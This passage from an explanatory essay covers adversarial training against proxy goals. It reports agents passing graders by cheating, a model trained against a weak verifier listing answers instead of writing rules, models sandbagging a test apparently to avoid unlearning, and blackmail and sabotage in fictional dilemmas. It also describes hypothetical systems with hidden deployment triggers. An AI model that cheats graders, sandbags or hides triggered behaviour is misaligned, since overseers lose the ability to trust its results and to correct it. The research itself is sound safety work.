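The practical version of the algorithm relaxes these conditions. It usually swaps new levels into the set during training and sometimes scores them by learnability. In simple mazes where the team could compute exact regret, the version using regret did much better than any other method on the worst solvable levels. In the harder XLand-Minigrid, the algorithm beat earlier methods only when it used learnability, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

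### Counting the proxies that remain

How well the generator keeps pace with the learner also depends on how many proxies each level rules out. In a simple example, a room has two doors, with cheese behind one of them. The room has 1,024 features, such as a lamp or a stripe on the floor, and each points to a door. The intended feature always points to the cheese, and the other 1,023 are possible proxies that point to the same door as it does in every ordinary level. The learner follows one feature at a time and never returns to one that has pointed to the wrong door.

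If the adversary sets every feature independently at random and puts the cheese where the intended feature points, each proxy has an even chance of being wrong on each level. Each level therefore rules out about half of the remaining proxies. After ten levels, the expected number of proxies left is 1,023 / 2^10, or about one. After 17 levels, the chance that any remain is below 1 percent.

If the adversary reverses only the feature that the learner is following, each level rules out one proxy, so the adversary may need 1,023 rounds.

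Regret doesn't distinguish between these strategies, because any level where the learner picks the wrong door has the maximum regret, whether the level rules out one proxy or all 1,023. An adversary that makes small edits, as ACCEL does, may tend towards the slow strategy because it leaves most features unchanged.

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) analyses a formal version of this problem, in which a learner proposes a rule and receives an example that the rule gets wrong. If each of n possible rules marks a different item, a worst-case adversary can force n − 1 rounds. With random counterexamples, each wrong guess has an even chance of revealing the answer, so the learner needs about two rounds on average.

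A similar result holds for *symmetric* adversaries, which would choose the same counterexample if the learner's rule and the correct rule were swapped. The expected number of rounds is then proportional to the class's Littlestone dimension, a measure of complexity that can't exceed 10 for 1,024 rules. For random counterexamples, *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) gives an algorithm that needs at most about 24 rounds on average for that many rules, while an earlier algorithm needs about 10.

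The slow case also depends on the learner following a single rule. If it took a majority vote of all the features not yet ruled out, it would pick the wrong door only when at least half of them were wrong. Each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining features, so even a worst-case adversary could mislead it at most ten times.

### Where the count breaks down

Real proxies can combine features. For example, a learner might go left only when the lamp and the stripe both point left. About a million rules like this can be built from two of the 1,023 proxies. Ten random levels would leave about 1,000 of them, and 20 would leave about one. The number of levels is still manageable because doubling the number of rules adds only one level.

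Rules that include the intended feature are much harder to remove. Suppose a learner follows the intended feature unless ten other features form one particular pattern, and then picks the opposite door. It makes a mistake in only 1 of every 1,024 random levels. Ten random levels have about a 1 percent chance of exposing the mistake, and it takes about 710 levels to reach an even chance. If the pattern involved 20 features, the mistake would occur about once in a million levels. Random variation therefore works well for removing simple proxies, but finding rare combinations calls for a search that can move toward them step by step.

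A learner could also keep its proxy and memorise the levels where the proxy fails. It would then do well in every level the adversary had found but still pursue the proxy everywhere else. The cheese experiments suggest that networks don't usually do this. Some mice learned to find cheese in many places where they had probably never seen it, though others had blind spots on particular squares.

Finally, the count assumes the adversary can vary every feature. If the software always sets 20 of the proxies to match the intended feature, no number of levels will rule them out.

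### When the learner stops responding

Even the right level does little good if the learner can no longer learn from it. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*. They trained agents with level replay for two billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks in three sizes.

In the largest tasks, the network's weights grew the most and its internal features became less varied. The critic also got worse at ranking situations by the return that followed. Replay kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved, even though their learnability was low. The researchers compare this to regret stagnation, the problem ReMiDi addresses, but suggest that the learner itself may have deteriorated here.

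They then changed the learner but kept the same rule for choosing levels. They limited the size of the learner's weights and had the critic predict probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number. Together the changes improved results with level replay, ACCEL, Sampling For Learnability and domain randomization. When they extended training on the smallest tasks to five billion steps, the original agent's return declined while the modified agent's kept rising.

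In another test, agents trained on small tasks, then medium ones, then small ones again. The ordinary agent lost much of what it had gained on medium tasks, while the stabilized agent kept more. This suggests that stabilization could also help an agent retain what it learned from an adversary's earlier levels.

The evidence comes from one benchmark and one learning algorithm, and it concerns skill, not proxy goals. The researchers also don't claim to have shown that the deterioration causes the poor performance. A learner that stays adaptable might give up proxies sooner, but it might also form new ones sooner.

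### Goals that outlast their training

An old proxy can also persist after the training target changes. Brown and Young trained maze agents in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

Early goals also inhibited later ones when the two shared a feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued the cross shape much less than one trained only on the red cross.

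Their model of this process gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's score is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until its score reaches a target. As an illustration, let the target be 1 and suppose that all features are equally easy to learn:

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
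| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

After the first stage, a red cross already scores 0.50 because it is red. The second stage adds only another 0.50, split between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing the old shape twice as much as the new one.

The agents' choices depended more on their whole training history than on the order of its stages. A version of the model that ignored the order fitted these choices almost as well as the full model, with an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151. A version that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.204.

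The mazes used to show persistence contained only one object during training, so the second stage removed the old goal without ever making the agent choose against it. These results are therefore limited evidence for starting the adversary as early as possible. In Brown and Young's model, training with an unrewarded object in view usually lowers the value of that object's features. An adversary should therefore leave the dish in the maze when it moves the cheese, so that the mouse can learn that the dish is worth nothing.

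Starting early also helps because the best-return estimates of regret work better while the mouse still moves fairly randomly. But an untrained mouse has high regret in nearly every solvable maze, so high regret doesn't identify the mazes that separate the proxy from the intended goal. Some proxies also appear only once the learner is skilled, as with the agent that learned to chop down all its trees.

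A sensible compromise is to vary as many features as possible from the start, add the regret-based search once the learner can solve ordinary levels, and keep both running until training ends. Nobody has tested this schedule against proxies. Brown and Young's experiments had no adversary, used one network design and trained each agent with a single random seed.

### Situations that nobody can build in training

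No schedule helps if the adversary can't produce the situation that would expose the problem. AI safety researchers were debating this in 2019, about systems much more capable than these mice. One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. Suppose a system behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The system can check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to build the test. If someone later published the factors, the system could come across them after deployment.

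Another example of a trigger was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019, an adversary couldn't have put such a proof in a training level, or even shown that one existed. The date is a more ordinary trigger. An adversary can fake next year's date, but it can't supply all of next year's news.

The argument is most worrying for a system that behaves well in training in order to do something else later, because it would have a reason to look for signs that training was over. A mouse that learned to seek the corner because the cheese was usually there is much less likely to depend on such signs.

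One reply is that the adversary can describe a situation without building it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The risk is then roughly that of the worst description:

P(bad behaviour) ≈ max over descriptions of [ P(the situation occurs) × P(bad behaviour in that situation) ]

Training would penalize the system for a high value. But nobody can measure the second probability by running the system, so the overseer has to estimate it by examining the system's internals. This requires much better tools for understanding networks than existed in 2019. Critics also worried that the penalty would train a system to look acceptable to the overseer. The response was that the overseer only has to catch problems before the system becomes deceptive, so the remaining difficulty is ordinary overfitting.

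A second reply is to make training and deployment indistinguishable, so that the system can't restrict its bad behaviour to deployment. Suppose that it has behaved acceptably in all n training episodes and that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in m deployed episodes is then m / (m + n + 1). After a million training episodes, that chance is about 1 percent for 10,000 deployed episodes and about 50 percent for a million.

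This reply conflicts with adversarial training, which deliberately fills training with unusual levels. A system could learn to recognize those levels and behave differently in ordinary ones. A designer who wants the statistical guarantee therefore also needs many training episodes that look just like deployment.

### Signs that the adversary is falling behind

Low measured regret is a poor indicator because the search may be failing. The table lists more useful signs. Most of the checks are inferred from the results above and have not been tested.

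| Sign | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses levels that expose a known proxy no more often than random sampling does | The search or the regret estimate is failing | Widen the edits, or compare the estimate with exact regret in a small copy of the task |
| Levels keep a high priority while success on them stays near zero | The levels are impossible, or the learner has stopped learning | Train a fresh network on those levels |
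| The learner fails levels that it used to solve | Training is cycling, or the learner is forgetting | Bring old levels back into training |
| The learner solves a stored level but fails after an irrelevant change to it | It has memorised exceptions | Vary many features at once |
| The weights keep growing and the critic ranks outcomes less accurately | The learner is becoming harder to train | Limit the weights and change how the critic predicts returns |

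Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked the first sign in all three of their games, and it appeared in Keys and Chests when the adversaries used estimated regret.

A designer who doesn't know the real proxies can plant one, for example by placing a coloured marker beside the goal in nearly every level. The designer can then count the training steps from when the learner starts following the marker to when the adversary's levels make it stop, and the steps the learner then takes to adopt another planted marker. If the first count is consistently larger, the learner is adopting proxies faster than the adversary is removing them. Neither count was reported for the maze and robot experiments, and the closest measurements come from language models.

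## Applying the search to language-model agents and their automatic graders

Language-model agents write and run commands to carry out tasks such as fixing software, and a program usually grades the result. The search therefore has a different purpose than in unsupervised environment design, where the designer trusts the reward and the adversary varies the maze. Here the grader is the likely proxy, because it checks for something that normally comes with finished work, such as passing tests, and an agent may find a way to pass the tests without doing the work.

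An agent that gets full marks this way has zero measured regret, like the robot that hid the dirt. The search therefore has to look for high scores that the agent didn't earn. When it finds one, the developer repairs the grader.

### How many graders an agent can fool

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models can pass a task's grader without solving the task. They told three frontier models to try this on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the graders' code. A language-model judge read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 75 percent of them as cheating. These came from 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, the models passed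 47 of the 89 graders by cheating.

Some tasks had several weaknesses. In one server-configuration task, the agents found three unrelated ways to imitate a finished setup, so blocking one would have left the other two available.

### Repairing graders in a loop

Zeng and colleagues then built a system that repairs graders automatically. It first moves the grader into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce, which makes direct tampering much harder. After that, it runs up to 15 rounds on each task:

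1. An attacking model reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a repairing model edits the grader, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy.
3. The system checks the repair. A reviewer looks for changes to what the task requires, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh model must be able to solve the task without seeing the grader.
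4. If a check fails, the repairing model tries again with a report of what went wrong. Otherwise the repaired grader becomes the next target.

On Terminal Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did both the attacking and the repairing. The researchers tested whether its repairs would hold against stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They gave Opus 5 three attempts at each of 102 tasks under several sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when Opus 5 tried to solve the task honestly, to cheat without hints, and to cheat after reading the grader's code.

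| Stage | Honest success | Cheating, no hints | Cheating, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Isolated grader, 0 rounds | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Isolation alone more than halved the cheating rate without hints but barely lowered it when Opus 5 could read the code. The repairs then reduced both rates, but more and more slowly. Without hints, the rate fell by about 6 points per round in the first two rounds and by 1 point in total over the last ten. With the code visible, it fell by nearly 10 points per round at first and by less than 1 at the end. Even at that final pace, it would take another 80 rounds to reach zero.

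Part of the slowdown may come from the procedure, which usually stops working on a task once the attacker fails three times against a repaired grader. It may also reflect the limits of what the attacker can find. When the researchers hid the grader's code from Luna during the loop, the final graders were much weaker, and Opus 5, which could see the code, beat them in 91.2 percent of attempts. A stronger attacker might therefore find more flaws to repair, but the aim was to see how far a weaker one could get with more computation.

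The loop made some graders hard to fool but left most of them vulnerable to an agent that can read their code. With the code visible, Opus 5 fooled 73 of the 102 final graders at least once, and it succeeded in about 88 percent of its attempts on those 73. It never fooled the other 29, so the averages represent neither group well.

A cheaper approach is to collect many attacks and repair the grader once. Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks per task against the isolated grader, then made a single repair that had to pass the same checks. This cost $0.24 per task in model fees, compared with about $1.45 for the full loop. Opus 5 still cheated in 24.5 percent of attempts without hints and 83.3 percent with the code visible, both higher rates than after two rounds of the loop. One reason is that a repair can have weaknesses that only an attack on the repaired grader will find.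 In one software task, the single repair still relied on a component that the agent could interfere with, and Opus 5 beat the grader in all three attempts. The loop found and removed that weakness, and Opus 5 then failed all three times.

The checks on honest work were essential. Without them, the loop reduced cheating with the code visible from 63.1 to 57.5 percent, but honest success also fell, to 71.2 percent. A grader that rejects everything would prevent all cheating, so a fall in cheating means little unless honest work still passes.

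The results varied on two other benchmarks. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Opus 5's rate of cheating without hints fell from 93.1 percent to zero, but with the code visible it still cheated successfully in 81.1 percent of attempts. The grader has to run the agent's program to time it, so isolation can't fully separate the two. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, cheating without hints fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent. Across all three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally cheat on 295 tasks without hints. After the repairs, it failed to cheat in all three attempts on 201 of them.

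In every cheating test, the instructions told the agent to cheat, so the figures measure how well a grader resists attack, not how often an agent would attack it. The attacking models also never trained on their successes. In reinforcement learning, an agent that cheats by accident is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to do it again. It could also learn how a grader works from thousands of graded attempts, without seeing the code. Zeng and colleagues did not run their loop alongside training, which they leave to future work.

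### When the model trains against the grader

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did train the model, using a simple logic task. The model reads descriptions of several trains and must write a general rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak grader checks only that the answer gives the right direction for each train shown, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter grader renames all the trains and cars and checks the same answer again. A real rule still works but the list fails, so the renamed task serves as a distinguishing level.

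The researchers trained two identical models, one with each grader. With the weak grader, a gap between the scores on the old and new names appeared partway through training and kept growing. With the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a better grader can prevent a shortcut from developing. But the researchers already knew which shortcut to block, and their measure can't detect one that still works after the renaming. They also studied only one kind of task.

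In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model and closed loopholes as the model found them. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings, each with written rules and a way of scoring outcomes. For 32 of them, the team took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. In each round, the model proposed six strategies, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. The system turned every successful exploit into a new rule and added it to the model's instructions. A strategy that broke one of these rules received no reward.

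After 10 rounds in the historical settings, the trained model had found loopholes matching 61 percent of the real amendments. The same model without training, but with its own growing list of rules, reached 43 percent. An attacker that never trains, like the one in Zeng and colleagues' loop, may miss exploits that a model in training would find. But drawing all 60 strategies from the untrained model at once reached 54 percent in the historical settings, and in 20 fictional settings it reached 61 percent, compared with 52 percent for the trained model.

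Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest between loopholes and patches doesn't settle down. Their main evidence comes from longer runs of 100 rounds each in five settings.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
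| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The data support part of this conclusion. The model kept finding loopholes for all 100 rounds, and later strategies often reused an old mechanism, reworded to fit the new rules. But the loopholes didn't keep earning higher scores. Every setting reached its best score by round 50, and three did so by round 12.

The last column could also indicate a standstill, assuming a strategy passes when it breaks no rule. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, so the model learns nothing from a round in which all six strategies fail. The system also adds no new rule, because no exploit succeeded. Four of the five runs ended this way, but they may not have stopped for good, since a later batch might have contained a strategy that passed. The 17 percent in the remaining run matches one passing strategy in six.

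A standstill wouldn't necessarily be a success either. The training loop had no equivalent of replaying honest solutions, so the accumulated rules may have blocked honest strategies too. The patches also changed only the instructions, not the scoring, and Liu and colleagues say that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. As in the counting example, progress depends on how much each correction rules out, and banning one wording rules out much less than repairing the mechanism. Neither experiment trained a model against graders that kept improving and still had to accept honest work.

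*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes an alternative to repeatedly retraining learned graders. Usually, developers collect new human judgments of the current model's outputs, retrain the grader, train the model again and repeat. Each cycle is expensive, and the current outputs may not include those that later training will favour.

Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and the grader wrongly scores it 1 and everything else 0. Standard training rewards high scores but penalizes moving away from the original model. The optimal model under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), up to a common factor, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the bad answer's odds grow by a factor of about 485 million, so the model gives almost no other answer. Yet if people judged 1,000 of the original model's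 answers, there would be only a 0.1 percent chance that the bad answer was among them. In the proposed method, envelope sampling, people instead judge the outputs that later training is likely to reach. In a simplified theoretical model, no method of choosing outputs could need fewer judgments.

### Searching for situations that reveal a motive

Repairing a grader makes the reward more accurate, but a model can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers therefore also look for situations where a model's behaviour shows which goal it has learned.

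In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Gerson and Aditya describe lessons from building more than 20 such situations by hand. In one, a model takes an arithmetic test that determines whether its developers can deploy it. According to a file, if it scores above 50 percent, they will make it unlearn things instead of deploying it. In what looks like self-preservation, DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6 percent, although R1 could score close to 100.

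R1's written reasoning suggested another explanation. The instructions said the developers wanted to determine whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often took this as a request for a low score. When the researchers removed that sentence and made other changes to clarify what the user wanted, the rates fell to 4.2 percent for R1 and 0 for o3. The original test couldn't distinguish a model avoiding unlearning from one trying to follow instructions, because both would score low. The revised version also made the warning about unlearning less prominent, so clearer instructions may not explain the whole drop.

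An automated search could easily make the same mistake. If it only maximized the rate of bad behaviour, it would select the confusing test over the clear one. Gerson and Aditya recommend instructions with a single reasonable reading, a realistic setting and no cues that push the model towards misbehaving. They also look for surprising behaviour with several plausible causes, since an obvious cause leaves little to investigate.

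Two open-source tools automate building and running such tests. Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, is for exploration. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test. The auditor can simulate tools and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 starting descriptions. Because a model that recognizes a test may behave unusually well, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

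*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. The researcher names the behaviour, and Bloom generates and runs many scenarios designed to bring it out. To validate the tool, the team used hidden instructions to give models ten odd habits. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

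Bloom's results also depend on which model runs the scenarios. For one habit, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by only about 1 point on a 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but by about 6 when other models did. A low score can therefore mean that the search was poor. Because the researcher has to name the behaviour first, Bloom can't discover a proxy nobody has thought of. Petri is better suited to finding such proxies, though it also starts from descriptions that someone has supplied.

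### Training on the situations a search finds

Once a search has found situations where a model misbehaves, the obvious next step is to train on them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. The team generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not misbehave.

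This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent on the original tests. Responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas similar to those tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

A dataset less similar to the original tests generalized better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data improved results on the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that the model itself faced, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of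 how Claude should behave. When the team skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate on the original tests was 19 percent.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on the dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

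A model trained on an adversary's scenarios could likewise keep its old goal in other situations, and those scenarios would then no longer be a useful test. A designer can guard against this by holding some scenarios out of training, preferably ones from a different generator.

The experiments don't rule out that a better search would work. The dilemmas came from a fixed dataset, and no adversary looked for new kinds as the model improved. Most of the training also used example responses instead of rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Variety did help in another of their experiments, which added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety-training conversations. The requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them, but the model improved faster on the dilemmas.

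It is also unclear how long such gains last. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about the constitution survived further reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning used environments meant to make the model harmless. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. In a separate project on automating this kind of research, Anthropic did not test whether the gains survived extensive training on other tasks, and cautioned that tests like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. New scenarios continue to expose problems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

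### Minimax regret in language-model training

The guarantee against proxy goals in the maze experiments came from minimax regret. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, use a similar name for a different objective. They train a language model on a few fixed sources of data, such as separate sets of logic and arithmetic puzzles, and try to keep choosing the source where the model currently does worst. They estimate performance from recent batches and give extra weight to sources they haven't used lately.

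Let μₖ(θ) be the model's average loss on source k when its weights are θ. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the reward. Over T training steps, the paper defines regret as:

R = Σₜ maxₖ μₖ(θₜ) − T × maxₖ μₖ(θ*)

Here θₜ denotes the weights at step t, and θ* denotes the weights that minimize the worst-source loss. This regret measures how far the whole training run falls short of θ*. It doesn't measure how much the model could still improve on each source, and the method doesn't use that information to choose a source.

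The method is therefore closer to the lowest-return adversary from the maze experiments. Apart from the extra weight for neglected sources, it picks the source where the model performs worst, even if the model can't improve there any further.

It still achieved the highest worst-source accuracy on the sources the team chose in five of six settings in the main comparisons, which used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On common-sense questions, for example, accuracy in the worst category was 84.9 percent, compared with 77.9 percent when training drew evenly from all categories. A competing method, AutoMixAlign, comes closer to the regret used in the mazes because it compares the model's loss on each source with that of a specialist trained only on that source. One version did slightly better in one setting and about equally well in another, but AutoMixAlign needs a separate specialist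 for every source.

All of these tests measured accuracy, and none involved a proxy goal or a faulty grader. The method also doesn't check whether rewards are accurate. If a model learned to fool the grader for one source, its reward there would rise, and the method would shift training to the other sources without correcting the cheating.
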